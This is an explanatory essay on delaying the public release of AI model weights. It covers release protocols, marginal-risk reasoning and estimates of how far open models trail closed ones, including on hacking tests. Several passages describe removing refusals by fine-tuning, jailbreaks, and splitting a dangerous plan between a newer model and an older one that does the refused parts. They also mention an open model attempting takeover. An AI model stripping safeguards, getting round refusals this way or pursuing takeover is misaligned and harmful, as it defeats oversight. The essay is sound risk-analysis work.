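# Publishing AI model weights after a delay, once the frontier has moved on

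## What does it mean to publish a model's weights late?

A developer that publishes a model's weights late first offers the model only as a service on its own computers, then lets anyone download the model itself once more capable models exist. Meta did roughly this in 2026 with Muse Spark, a model for coding and multi-step tasks. Customers could pay to use version 1.2 from August, and in October the company put a version up for download, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Supporters hope to keep most of the benefits of openness without handing out the strongest systems on the day they appear. Some critics think the later date is still too early, and others think the wait does more harm than good.

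### Weights, hosted access and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that training on many examples sets these numbers, which then determine what the model produces from a given input. The downloadable Muse Spark has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

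Most people who use a leading model never download its weights. They have hosted access, which means that they type into a web page, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the developer's servers return the answer. A model has open weights when anyone may download the trained weights and run them, a definition Lambert (2026) gave to a Harvard class in *Open Language Models*. He reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which few do. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 survey, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

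Open models can also come with conditions. A company that sells access to Muse Spark's open version, or to Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, needs a separate agreement once it passes $20 million in revenue. Lambert adds that many such licence terms have never been tested in court.

### What changes at publication

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. It can remove the file from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. When a developer only offers hosted access, it can restrict the model, change it or switch it off. A developer that hasn't yet published can therefore extend the delay, but after publishing it can't withdraw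 the weights, even if somebody discovers a month later that the model is more dangerous than the tests suggested.

Publishing the weights also makes the safeguards optional. Developers usually train a hosted model to refuse some requests, and run filters and monitoring around it. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters and monitoring, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. NTIA points out that customising a model this way takes far less skill, money and computing power than building one, and that whoever removes the safeguards can share the result with everyone else. Safeguards on hosted models can also fail, because users find prompts that get around the refusals ("jailbreaks") and some developers let customers fine-tune through the API. NTIA concluded only that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

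The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model. In a submission to the same agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI sells hosted access and so has an interest in the comparison, but this point is true whoever makes it, because a developer receives no data from a copy running on someone else's hardware. Hospitals and banks value open weights for the same reason, since they can use a model without showing their data to a third party.

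A model's size partly limits who can use its published weights. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more specialised chips, so most people who have the files can't run them. NTIA thought that legal takedowns might work better on large models, because their users tend to depend on commercial data centres. Size may not be a reliable limit for long, since Meta tuned the open Muse Spark to run on two Apple desktop computers.

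### The proposal and its neighbours

The proposal combines a period of closed use with an intention, from early on, to open the weights afterwards. Without that intention, a developer might still publish a model after hosting it for two years, but nobody could have planned around the release. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 is a borderline case. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, dates its launch to 5 August 2026, with no public weights, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta said on 10 August that it planned to open them.

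The period of closed use also has to be long enough to matter. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. In ten days few stronger models appear and nobody learns much about misuse, so for this debate such a short wait is close to immediate release. RedMonk also thinks that most early delays were for safety reviews, while most recent ones are for commercial reasons. A delay can serve its purpose whatever the motive, but a developer that waits for commercial reasons has little reason to publish once the safety case allows it.

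Keeping a model's weights private permanently, as is normal for the models behind Claude and ChatGPT, avoids the irreversible step of publishing them. It also means that nobody outside the company can study or adapt the weights, or keep running the model after the company withdraws it.

A different compromise is to keep the flagship closed and publish a separate, weaker model beside it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Ben Brooks, who argues for openness in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), notes that the company approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than closed frontier models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, is another example. This approach gives people a weaker model on day one, but not the model that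 millions of customers have been probing on the company's servers. The advantage of late publication is that the evidence from hosted use concerns the same model that is eventually released. Meta's release of Muse Spark is a partial exception. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that the open version is Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training, to suit use beyond the controls on Meta's own services.

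*Position* (2025) argues that governments should require frontier laboratories to release "analog" models, capped at a small fraction of the flagship's size, and should also specify a release lag for them. A staged release, in NTIA's sense, widens access step by step, for instance by giving the weights to vetted researchers before anyone else. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Late publication is a staged release that ends with the weights available for public download.

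### The release delay and the open-closed gap

People in this debate often confuse the release delay with the open-closed gap. The release delay is the time from the day the public first hears of a model or can use it to the day its weights come out. The open-closed gap is the time from the day a closed model reaches some level of performance to the day an open-weight model, usually from a different company, matches it.

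Kimi K3 shows how much a model's release delay can differ from its lag behind closed models. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to HFS Research's *LLM rivals bunch up on performance*. That is a release delay of 11 days. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the lag. He takes the date a model's weights became public, looks back for a publicly available closed model that had already scored at least as well on a fixed index, and counts the days between. For Kimi K3 he got 95 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot AI finished a model of that quality about three months after another developer had, rather than withholding a finished model for 95 days.

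Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap is not evidence that developers are deliberately delaying the release of weights, but it does interact with such delays. If a leading developer withholds its best model's weights for a year while rivals keep closing the gap in four months, an equally strong open model will have been available for eight months by the time the weights are published.

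### Behind what?

People often propose a rule that developers should publish models "a generation behind". The phrase has at least three meanings. The model might be behind its developer's own newest model, behind the best closed model from any company, or behind the best model that people can already download.

By these measures, Muse Spark 1.2 fell behind at very different times. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta launched version 1.3 on 2 September, so 1.2 was out of date among Meta's own models after 28 days. (It is unclear whether the step from 1.2 to 1.3 counts as a generation, since the word has no fixed length.) Compared with the best closed models, it was probably behind from the start, at least in coding. In mid-July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used composite of tests,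 while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Kimi K3 scored 57. In Meta's own results, the open Muse Spark scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85. The inference is loose, because these are different tests and the open version isn't identical to the hosted one.

The comparison with open models gives no single date for publication. On that coding test, an open competitor, Kimi K3, was already ahead, and Moonshot AI had promised to release its weights nine days before Muse Spark 1.2 launched. But when the open Muse Spark came out in October, it beat Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools. A strict reading of "behind the best open model" would therefore have allowed Meta to publish in August based on coding, but required it to keep waiting based on tool use. Meta published on 15 October, 71 days after the hosted launch, and kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

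A model nearer the frontier would meet the conditions on different dates. Suppose Anthropic had planned to publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 late. Raschka's figures imply that the model appeared on 1 September 2026 and that an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched its score 64 days later, on 4 November. Under a rule tied to open rivals, Anthropic would have published the weights then. Under a rule tied to the best closed model, it would have published them when a stronger closed model appeared. That had happened by 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking with 368 points, against 337 for the best open model. The date also depends on which models count. Raschka includes only models the public can use, so a more capable model that a company kept internal would not change his frontier.

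The choice of meaning matters because each one addresses a different concern. If the developer already offers a newer model, that mainly suggests that publishing the old one will cost the company fewer sales. If stronger closed models exist elsewhere, defenders may have better tools than the attackers who download the old weights. The existence of an equally strong open model relates most directly to what NTIA calls marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other technology.

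### Who is interested, and why

Releasing weights late appeals to developers partly because they can charge for a model while it is new, then give it away when its commercial value has fallen, in return for goodwill, recruits and a community that builds on their work. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, on the objection to giving it away sooner: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

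Safety researchers arrive at delayed release by relaxing the view that dangerous models should stay closed permanently. In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Sam Marks calls a ban on open-sourcing dangerous models naive if taken literally, since publishing GPT-5 would hardly be a catastrophic risk in a world that already had aligned superintelligence. He would let a developer open-source a system once the developer had identified and disclosed the threats it enables and society had put protections in place. To illustrate, he imagines a world where the best open model is always two years behind the best proprietary one, which is already in use throughout the economy.

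Advocates of openness are split over late publication. Lambert lists scientific understanding, resistance to concentrated power and freedom among the reasons people want open models. Publishing weights late helps somewhat with scientific understanding, but it does much less to counter concentrated power, because a few companies still hold the newest capabilities. Brooks makes roughly this complaint when he warns of a "new form of digital feudalism".

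Governments consider both security and competition. In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and advised the US government to track how long open models take to match closed ones. Two years later, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which reviews practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, finds no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment.

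## Why would an older model be safer to publish than a new one?

A two-year-old model has the same abilities it had at launch, so the safety argument for waiting has to rest on what changes outside the model. Supporters point to three changes: people have learned what the model can do, much the same capability has become available elsewhere, and defences have improved, partly because defenders now have stronger models. Any of these can hold for a given model without the others.

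### Marks's protocol

Sam Marks turned the argument into a procedure in November 2023. In *Thoughts on open source AI* he imagines a company, Mesa, that wants to publish the weights of a model called camelidAI, in a world where a much more capable and well-behaved proprietary model already exists. Before Mesa may publish, someone has to work through four steps. (Marks leaves open whether that is Mesa, the government or a third party.)

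1. Evaluate camelidAI for serious new harms. The evaluators get every tool that later users would have, so they can fine-tune the model, build software around it and call on the stronger model. They might ask the stronger model for a long list of takeover plans, then fine-tune camelidAI to carry out the steps.
2. Disclose any dangerous abilities to the government, an outside monitor or the people at risk.
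3. Make society robust to those abilities. If camelidAI can write targeted phishing emails as well as an expert, make sure a free tool that reliably catches them is in wide use. If it can talk a layperson through making a new pathogen, shut down the DNA-synthesis companies that don't screen their orders, or force them to screen with the stronger model.
4. Publish, once someone has certified that society can cope with everyone having camelidAI.

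Some models would need no delay. Marks thought Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, probably enabled no significant new harms, so it needed no preparation. A model that could explain how to turn rocks and air into a black hole would never be published, because nobody could prepare for that.

Marks modelled the protocol on how cryptographers handle security flaws. A researcher who breaks a widely used scheme tells the affected parties, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a function that much security software relied on, it announced the break but withheld the working method for 90 days while people switched to alternatives. The deadline pushes the affected parties to act, and publication helps other researchers find similar flaws. Researchers have also studied how long the wait should be, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026)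 cites a derivation of the socially optimal delay by Arora, Telang and Xu.

Marks points out that the protocol departs from this practice in two ways. Mesa can't set a deadline, so if a defence takes ten years to develop, Mesa waits ten years. Mesa also has to do part of the work of fixing the problem, whereas in cryptography the affected parties do it. Marks accepts that everyone else could then delay indefinitely, and suggests that governments fine companies that do.

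I'd expect that to be the protocol's weak point in practice, since the deadline is much of what makes disclosure work for software.

A commenter on the post also argued that nobody has an incentive to certify that a model can be released, so by default nobody will. In a July 2024 Twitter thread, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who credits Marks with the idea, proposed a fixed period instead, because bureaucracy and special interests could easily stall an open-ended process. He wanted to require the period only if open models looked likely to catch up with closed ones. At the time he thought they trailed by a year or two, which he considered about right. Epoch AI estimates the gap at four months for 2026, so his condition is much closer to being met.

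Another commenter described a problem with setting a fixed period. People will claim that four years is surely enough to put a biodefence plan in place, then push for release four years later even though the plan doesn't exist.

Other commenters thought the protocol would amount to a ban. The range of possible "novel harms" is enormous, especially when evaluators may combine the model with any other tool, and one commenter doubted that even closed models would pass. Small teams couldn't afford the evaluations. One reply was to apply the protocol only to foundation models, such as those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Marks himself thought the protocol might become "a ban on open source AI with extra steps" if dangerous capabilities arrive soon and defences don't. If progress is slower, as many advocates of openness expect, it becomes a rule to evaluate models and then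 publish them. He liked that it would suit whichever side was right, though he endorsed his own post only about 50%.

### Do people know the risks by then?

After months of hosted use and outside testing, people will know more about a model than they did at launch, and what they learn may be a reason to keep it closed. If testers find eight months after launch that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, the wait has been useful because the developer can still decide not to publish. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to postpone the decision, but not to promise at launch to publish whatever happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (who has since joined Meta), rejects any commitment to release weights regardless of the risks.

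A clean record is harder to interpret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told NTIA that no method can reliably rule out a capability, even after training. People keep finding new prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods that get more out of existing models, so a model that looked harmless could become dangerous after release, when nobody can recall it. Hosted users also use the model with its safeguards on, so their experience is a poor guide to what it could do after hostile fine-tuning. Developers have to test for that separately.

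This part of the protocol worried Marks most. The public far outnumbers the evaluators, who may have no better tools. The world can also change after the release. In his example, a camelidAI is safe alongside today's best proprietary model but dangerous in combination with that model's successor, released a few months later.

One commenter replied that researchers now have enough experience with fine-tuning and similar methods to guess how much further they could push a model, and to leave a safety margin. Another put the chance of a sudden large jump at perhaps 1–5%, and thought the risk might be worth accepting because there are probably bigger threats than open models. Waiting helps somewhat, since a developer can retest a year-old model with every technique that appeared during the year, though not with techniques that appear later.

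### What counts as "available elsewhere"?

If people can already get a capability, publishing another model that has it should add little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six questions for assessing this added risk, which it calls marginal risk. The first three are who might misuse a model and how, how much of that harm occurs without open models, and what defences exist. The other three are what evidence shows that open models add to the harm, how easily defences could adapt, and what the analysis assumes. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk.

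The answers vary a lot by type of harm. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because defenders can run the same searches on their own code. They rated the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Open image models made these much easier to produce, many run on a phone or laptop, and good defences seemed hard to find. The cybersecurity rating may be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't shift dramatically, but by August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, was describing AI systems as very good, maybe superhuman, at hacking.

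"Available elsewhere" can mean that a company offers a stronger model on its own servers, or that anyone can download a comparable one. The difference matters a lot to an attacker. Alexander remarks on how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable refuses when a user asks it about biology. Someone planning a biological attack doesn't gain much from a capable model that won't help, but does gain something new if another company publishes an older, weaker model whose refusals they can remove. Users sometimes get around a hosted model's safeguards, so it is a partial substitute for the published one.

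In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in biological work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which people could already download, performed comparably. That comparison is more relevant to marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available.

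A model isn't safe to publish just because it is behind the closed frontier. It can be a year behind the best hosted system and still be the most capable model anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) partly overlook this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* when they recommend only light checks for releases well below the closed frontier, though they say elsewhere that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open models itself.

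Even an equally capable open model may not be a complete substitute. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, studied companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Their conditions for this to leave misuse risk unchanged apply to publication too:

- Attackers have to know about the other model. They might otherwise use a famous model that is less capable.
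- They have to be able to switch to it easily. Kimi K3 needs much more hardware than Muse Spark does, so an attacker with little money might find Muse Spark more useful even where the two score the same.
- The two models together mustn't be more useful than either alone. Williams and colleagues think this one is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths.

Accidents follow a different logic. If a model gives bad medical advice, more people using it means more harm, however many similar models exist.

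Williams and colleagues also stress how hard it is for a company to judge a competitor's model from public statements. Open weights reduce this problem because the company can download them and run its own tests.

### How the baseline rises

Comparing each release with the best open model so far has another problem. Suppose an unskilled attacker has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous project without AI. Five developers each follow the rule that they may publish a model if it raises this chance by no more than two percentage points over the best model already open.

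| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over best open model so far | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every release passes, and the attacker ends up eleven times as likely to succeed. If the developers had kept comparing with the world without AI, the rule would have blocked every release after the first. The rule also rewards small steps, because a developer whose model would add four points can publish a weaker version first and the full model afterwards. And if one careless company publishes the 11% model on the first day, the rule would immediately let everyone else go up to 13%.

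Delay slows the rise in the attacker's chance of success. If the developers publish two months apart, the fifth model comes out eight months after the first. If each waits six months after the previous release, the fifth comes out after two years. Defenders get an extra sixteen months, but if they don't use that time, the attacker's chance still reaches 11%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies the same danger in companies' safety policies, which are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose policies explicitly or implicitly compare their risks with those of competitors' models. They note that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example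 of ten companies that each add 1% risk in a month, for a total of 10%.

The developer of the fifth model can fairly reply that the fourth is already out. Keeping the fifth closed would reduce the total risk by at most two points, and the company would give up all the benefits of publishing. A commenter on the essay gave an extreme example in which three companies each have an 80% chance of building superintelligence and a 10% chance of having made it safe. Disaster is then about 89% likely, but removing one company lowers the figure by less than three points. Marginal risk correctly describes what one company can change by acting alone, but it is a bad way for a whole industry to decide how much risk to accept, because no one is held responsible for the total. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some places already deal with a version of this problem. They can hold each of several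 asbestos mines liable for a worker's cancer, even if the other mines would have caused it anyway.

Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release. A developer considering late publication would need to compare the old model both with today's open models and with those available at some fixed earlier date. The two comparisons may conflict, and then someone has to decide whether the total risk is already too high.

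### Time to build defences

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the delay is for. Once one developer reaches a level of capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. To explain why permanent control would fail, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large enough plot of land.

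Toner therefore treats the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping power companies and other infrastructure providers rework their security, building the newest AI capabilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks faster and developing broad-spectrum antivirals. Society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or delaying their spread, which is why she supports keeping new models private for a while. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation to complement limits on the models themselves.

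Somebody has to do all this work. Toner says that her lists are only a sketch, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several threats arrive within a few years. The passage of time alone doesn't show that a model has become safe to publish. Better evidence would be the share of DNA-synthesis companies that now screen their orders, or the number of hospitals that have fixed the flaws the model can exploit. Under Tse and colleagues' threshold, the same model can be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for another, depending on how resilient each is at the time of release.

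Stronger models can help with some of this work. A defender can use one to find and fix a program's flaws before an older model finds them. Toner agrees that this works to some extent in some cases, but a stronger model can't install the fix in every hospital or fill a warehouse with masks.

Alexander's essay makes a different argument based on time. He puts the lead of closed models at about six months, somewhat longer than Epoch AI's recent average, and thinks this limits the danger of an open model trying to take over. If the closed models are aligned (they reliably have the goals their developers intend), they'll have six months to warn people and help them prepare, and will keep an advantage afterwards. But the argument depends on aligning AI, which he says nobody currently knows how to do. He also doesn't claim that six months is enough to prepare for hackers or terrorists.

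### The old model is still dangerous

The main safety objection is that a newer model doesn't make an old one any less able to do harm. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, even if its developer has released much more capable models by then. A newer model can even make an old one more dangerous. In Marks's example, the new model supplies the harmless-looking parts of a plan, and the old model handles the parts that the new one refuses.

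A defence may also not arrive in time. Ngo expects attack to outpace defence in the long run, because human bodies will stay roughly as vulnerable as they are now even if people secure their infrastructure. One of Marks's commenters asked what would happen if the only proper defence against bioweapons were to monitor the entire internet. Another gave the milder example that it is probably easier to build a chatbot that people fall in love with than a technology that stops them. A plan to eventually publish every model needs a defence against every serious harm those models enable.

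Toner's point about falling costs is a good reply to part of this. The old model stays dangerous, but keeping it closed won't keep its capabilities scarce for long, because others will soon be able to build something similar. On her account, the choice mostly affects how much time society gets. She finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, want open releases of new capabilities delayed by a year or two. The reply is weaker for a model that nobody else is close to matching, since publishing it would take away time that defenders could otherwise have had.

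Alexander replies to the fear of misuse by predicting that governments, which rarely prepare for disasters, will react strongly after the first "foreshock". He argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an AI-assisted anthrax campaign that killed two people would be enough for governments to ban everything. He admits that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast. Even if a ban stopped the next release, people who had already downloaded earlier models would still have them.

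## How far behind the frontier are open models now?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are two months behind the best publicly available closed models on general tests, measured on the day an open model is published, and seven months behind on tests of hacking. After a four-month delay, a rival's open model might therefore match the withheld model in general ability but not in hacking, the ability that worries people most.

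### Measuring the gap

For each major open model since May 2024, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. (The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.)

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open model when Raschka wrote on 3 December, but the gap had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed.

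The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops. Gaps measured on the day of a release are therefore near their lowest, and averages over a whole period tend to be higher.

American open models are further behind. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Some older flagships fall between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

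### Estimates from general tests

Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated its capabilities index on random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

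That test is easy to pass, since an open model can meet it even if it is probably a little worse. If Epoch AI had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average would have been six months.

The longer figure fits better with how fast the frontier moves. The average gap was 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months. Six months is probably the better estimate of how long an open model takes to really match the frontier, at least for the first half of 2026. The gap had narrowed by 1 September, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 points on the same index, or a little over four months of progress.

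Mozilla made a separate estimate using data from METR, which measures models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In Mozilla's fit, open models are about 4.4 months behind and closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the closed model's horizon is twelve hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, the open model's is about seven.

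Mozilla also found that open models' horizons double faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and extending it that far is not a sound basis for planning a release.

### Estimates from hacking tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, ranging from novice to expert difficulty. Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

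The other kind is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, with 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

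AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models have been catching up on its tests. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap in general ability grew slightly, from three months (for January 2023 to October 2025) to four months in its 2026 estimate.

The gap in hacking ability has narrowed, but that may not last. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 matched only closed models released before those jumps, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar ones.

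Other estimates of the gap in hacking ability are similar. In April 2026, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had found open models trailing by about 5.7 months. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

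CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It doesn't give the gap in months. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the V8 engine of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. But Kimi K3 was only two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the general index in Mozilla's September survey.

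### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with four months on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on its simulated network. The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ more. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it only matched GPT-4, by then more than a year old, on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML.

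Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers tune harder to the public ones. AISI's results may understate open models' capabilities, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the ones it tested.

The gap also varies by type of work. In Mozilla's survey, Kimi K3 went straight to first place on a test of building web pages, so there was no gap on that task. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points (a rating scale borrowed from chess), the largest Elo lead on any test the two models shared. Developers ran most of those tests themselves. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

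Researchers also count the lag from different dates. Suppose a closed model leads from 1 January until a better one replaces it on 1 March, and an open model matches the January model on 1 April. Raschka would count from the January model's release and get 90 days. Under Epoch AI's description, read literally, the count starts on the last day when no closed model was significantly better than the open one, which gives about one month.

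All these estimates use release dates, which can be long after training finished. If a closed developer finishes a model in January and tests it for three months before releasing it, and an open developer finishes an equal model in July and publishes it immediately, the gap is three months by release date and six by training date. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Release dates are the right ones to use for a developer asking when people will be able to download something equivalent, but they understate how far ahead the leading companies are technically.

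A release delay can lengthen the measured gap. Raschka measures the gap up to the day the weights become public, so any figure for the open Muse Spark would include the 71 days Meta waited after launching the hosted version.

Epoch AI puts the gap between Chinese and American models at an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this gap differs from the one between open and closed models because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open.

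Some estimates from 2023 and 2024 put open models nearly two years behind closed ones. Those estimates are out of date, and comparing them with today's figure of four months exaggerates how much the gap has narrowed, because the tests and counting rules also changed.

### What the gap leaves out

A model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Harm depends on whether a model is good enough for a particular attack, which the number of days between releases doesn't measure. High scores on AISI's simulated networks don't prove that real attacks would work either, because those networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

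The gap also doesn't reflect price. AISI found that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that did worse. An attacker could run DeepSeek about seventy times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts might make up for some of the difference in ability, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

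Someone who can download the best open model may still be unable to run it. On the general index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. For someone with a gaming computer, the relevant gap may therefore be closer to a year than to four months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* allows for this by counting a person as having access to a very large model only once they have both the weights and whatever else they need to use it. A criminal group with money to rent hardware could have both soon after release.

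### How often the lead changes hands

The best closed model usually doesn't stay the best for long. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Epoch AI counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, including some too small to be statistically significant, so clear changes were less frequent. Models can also share first place, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

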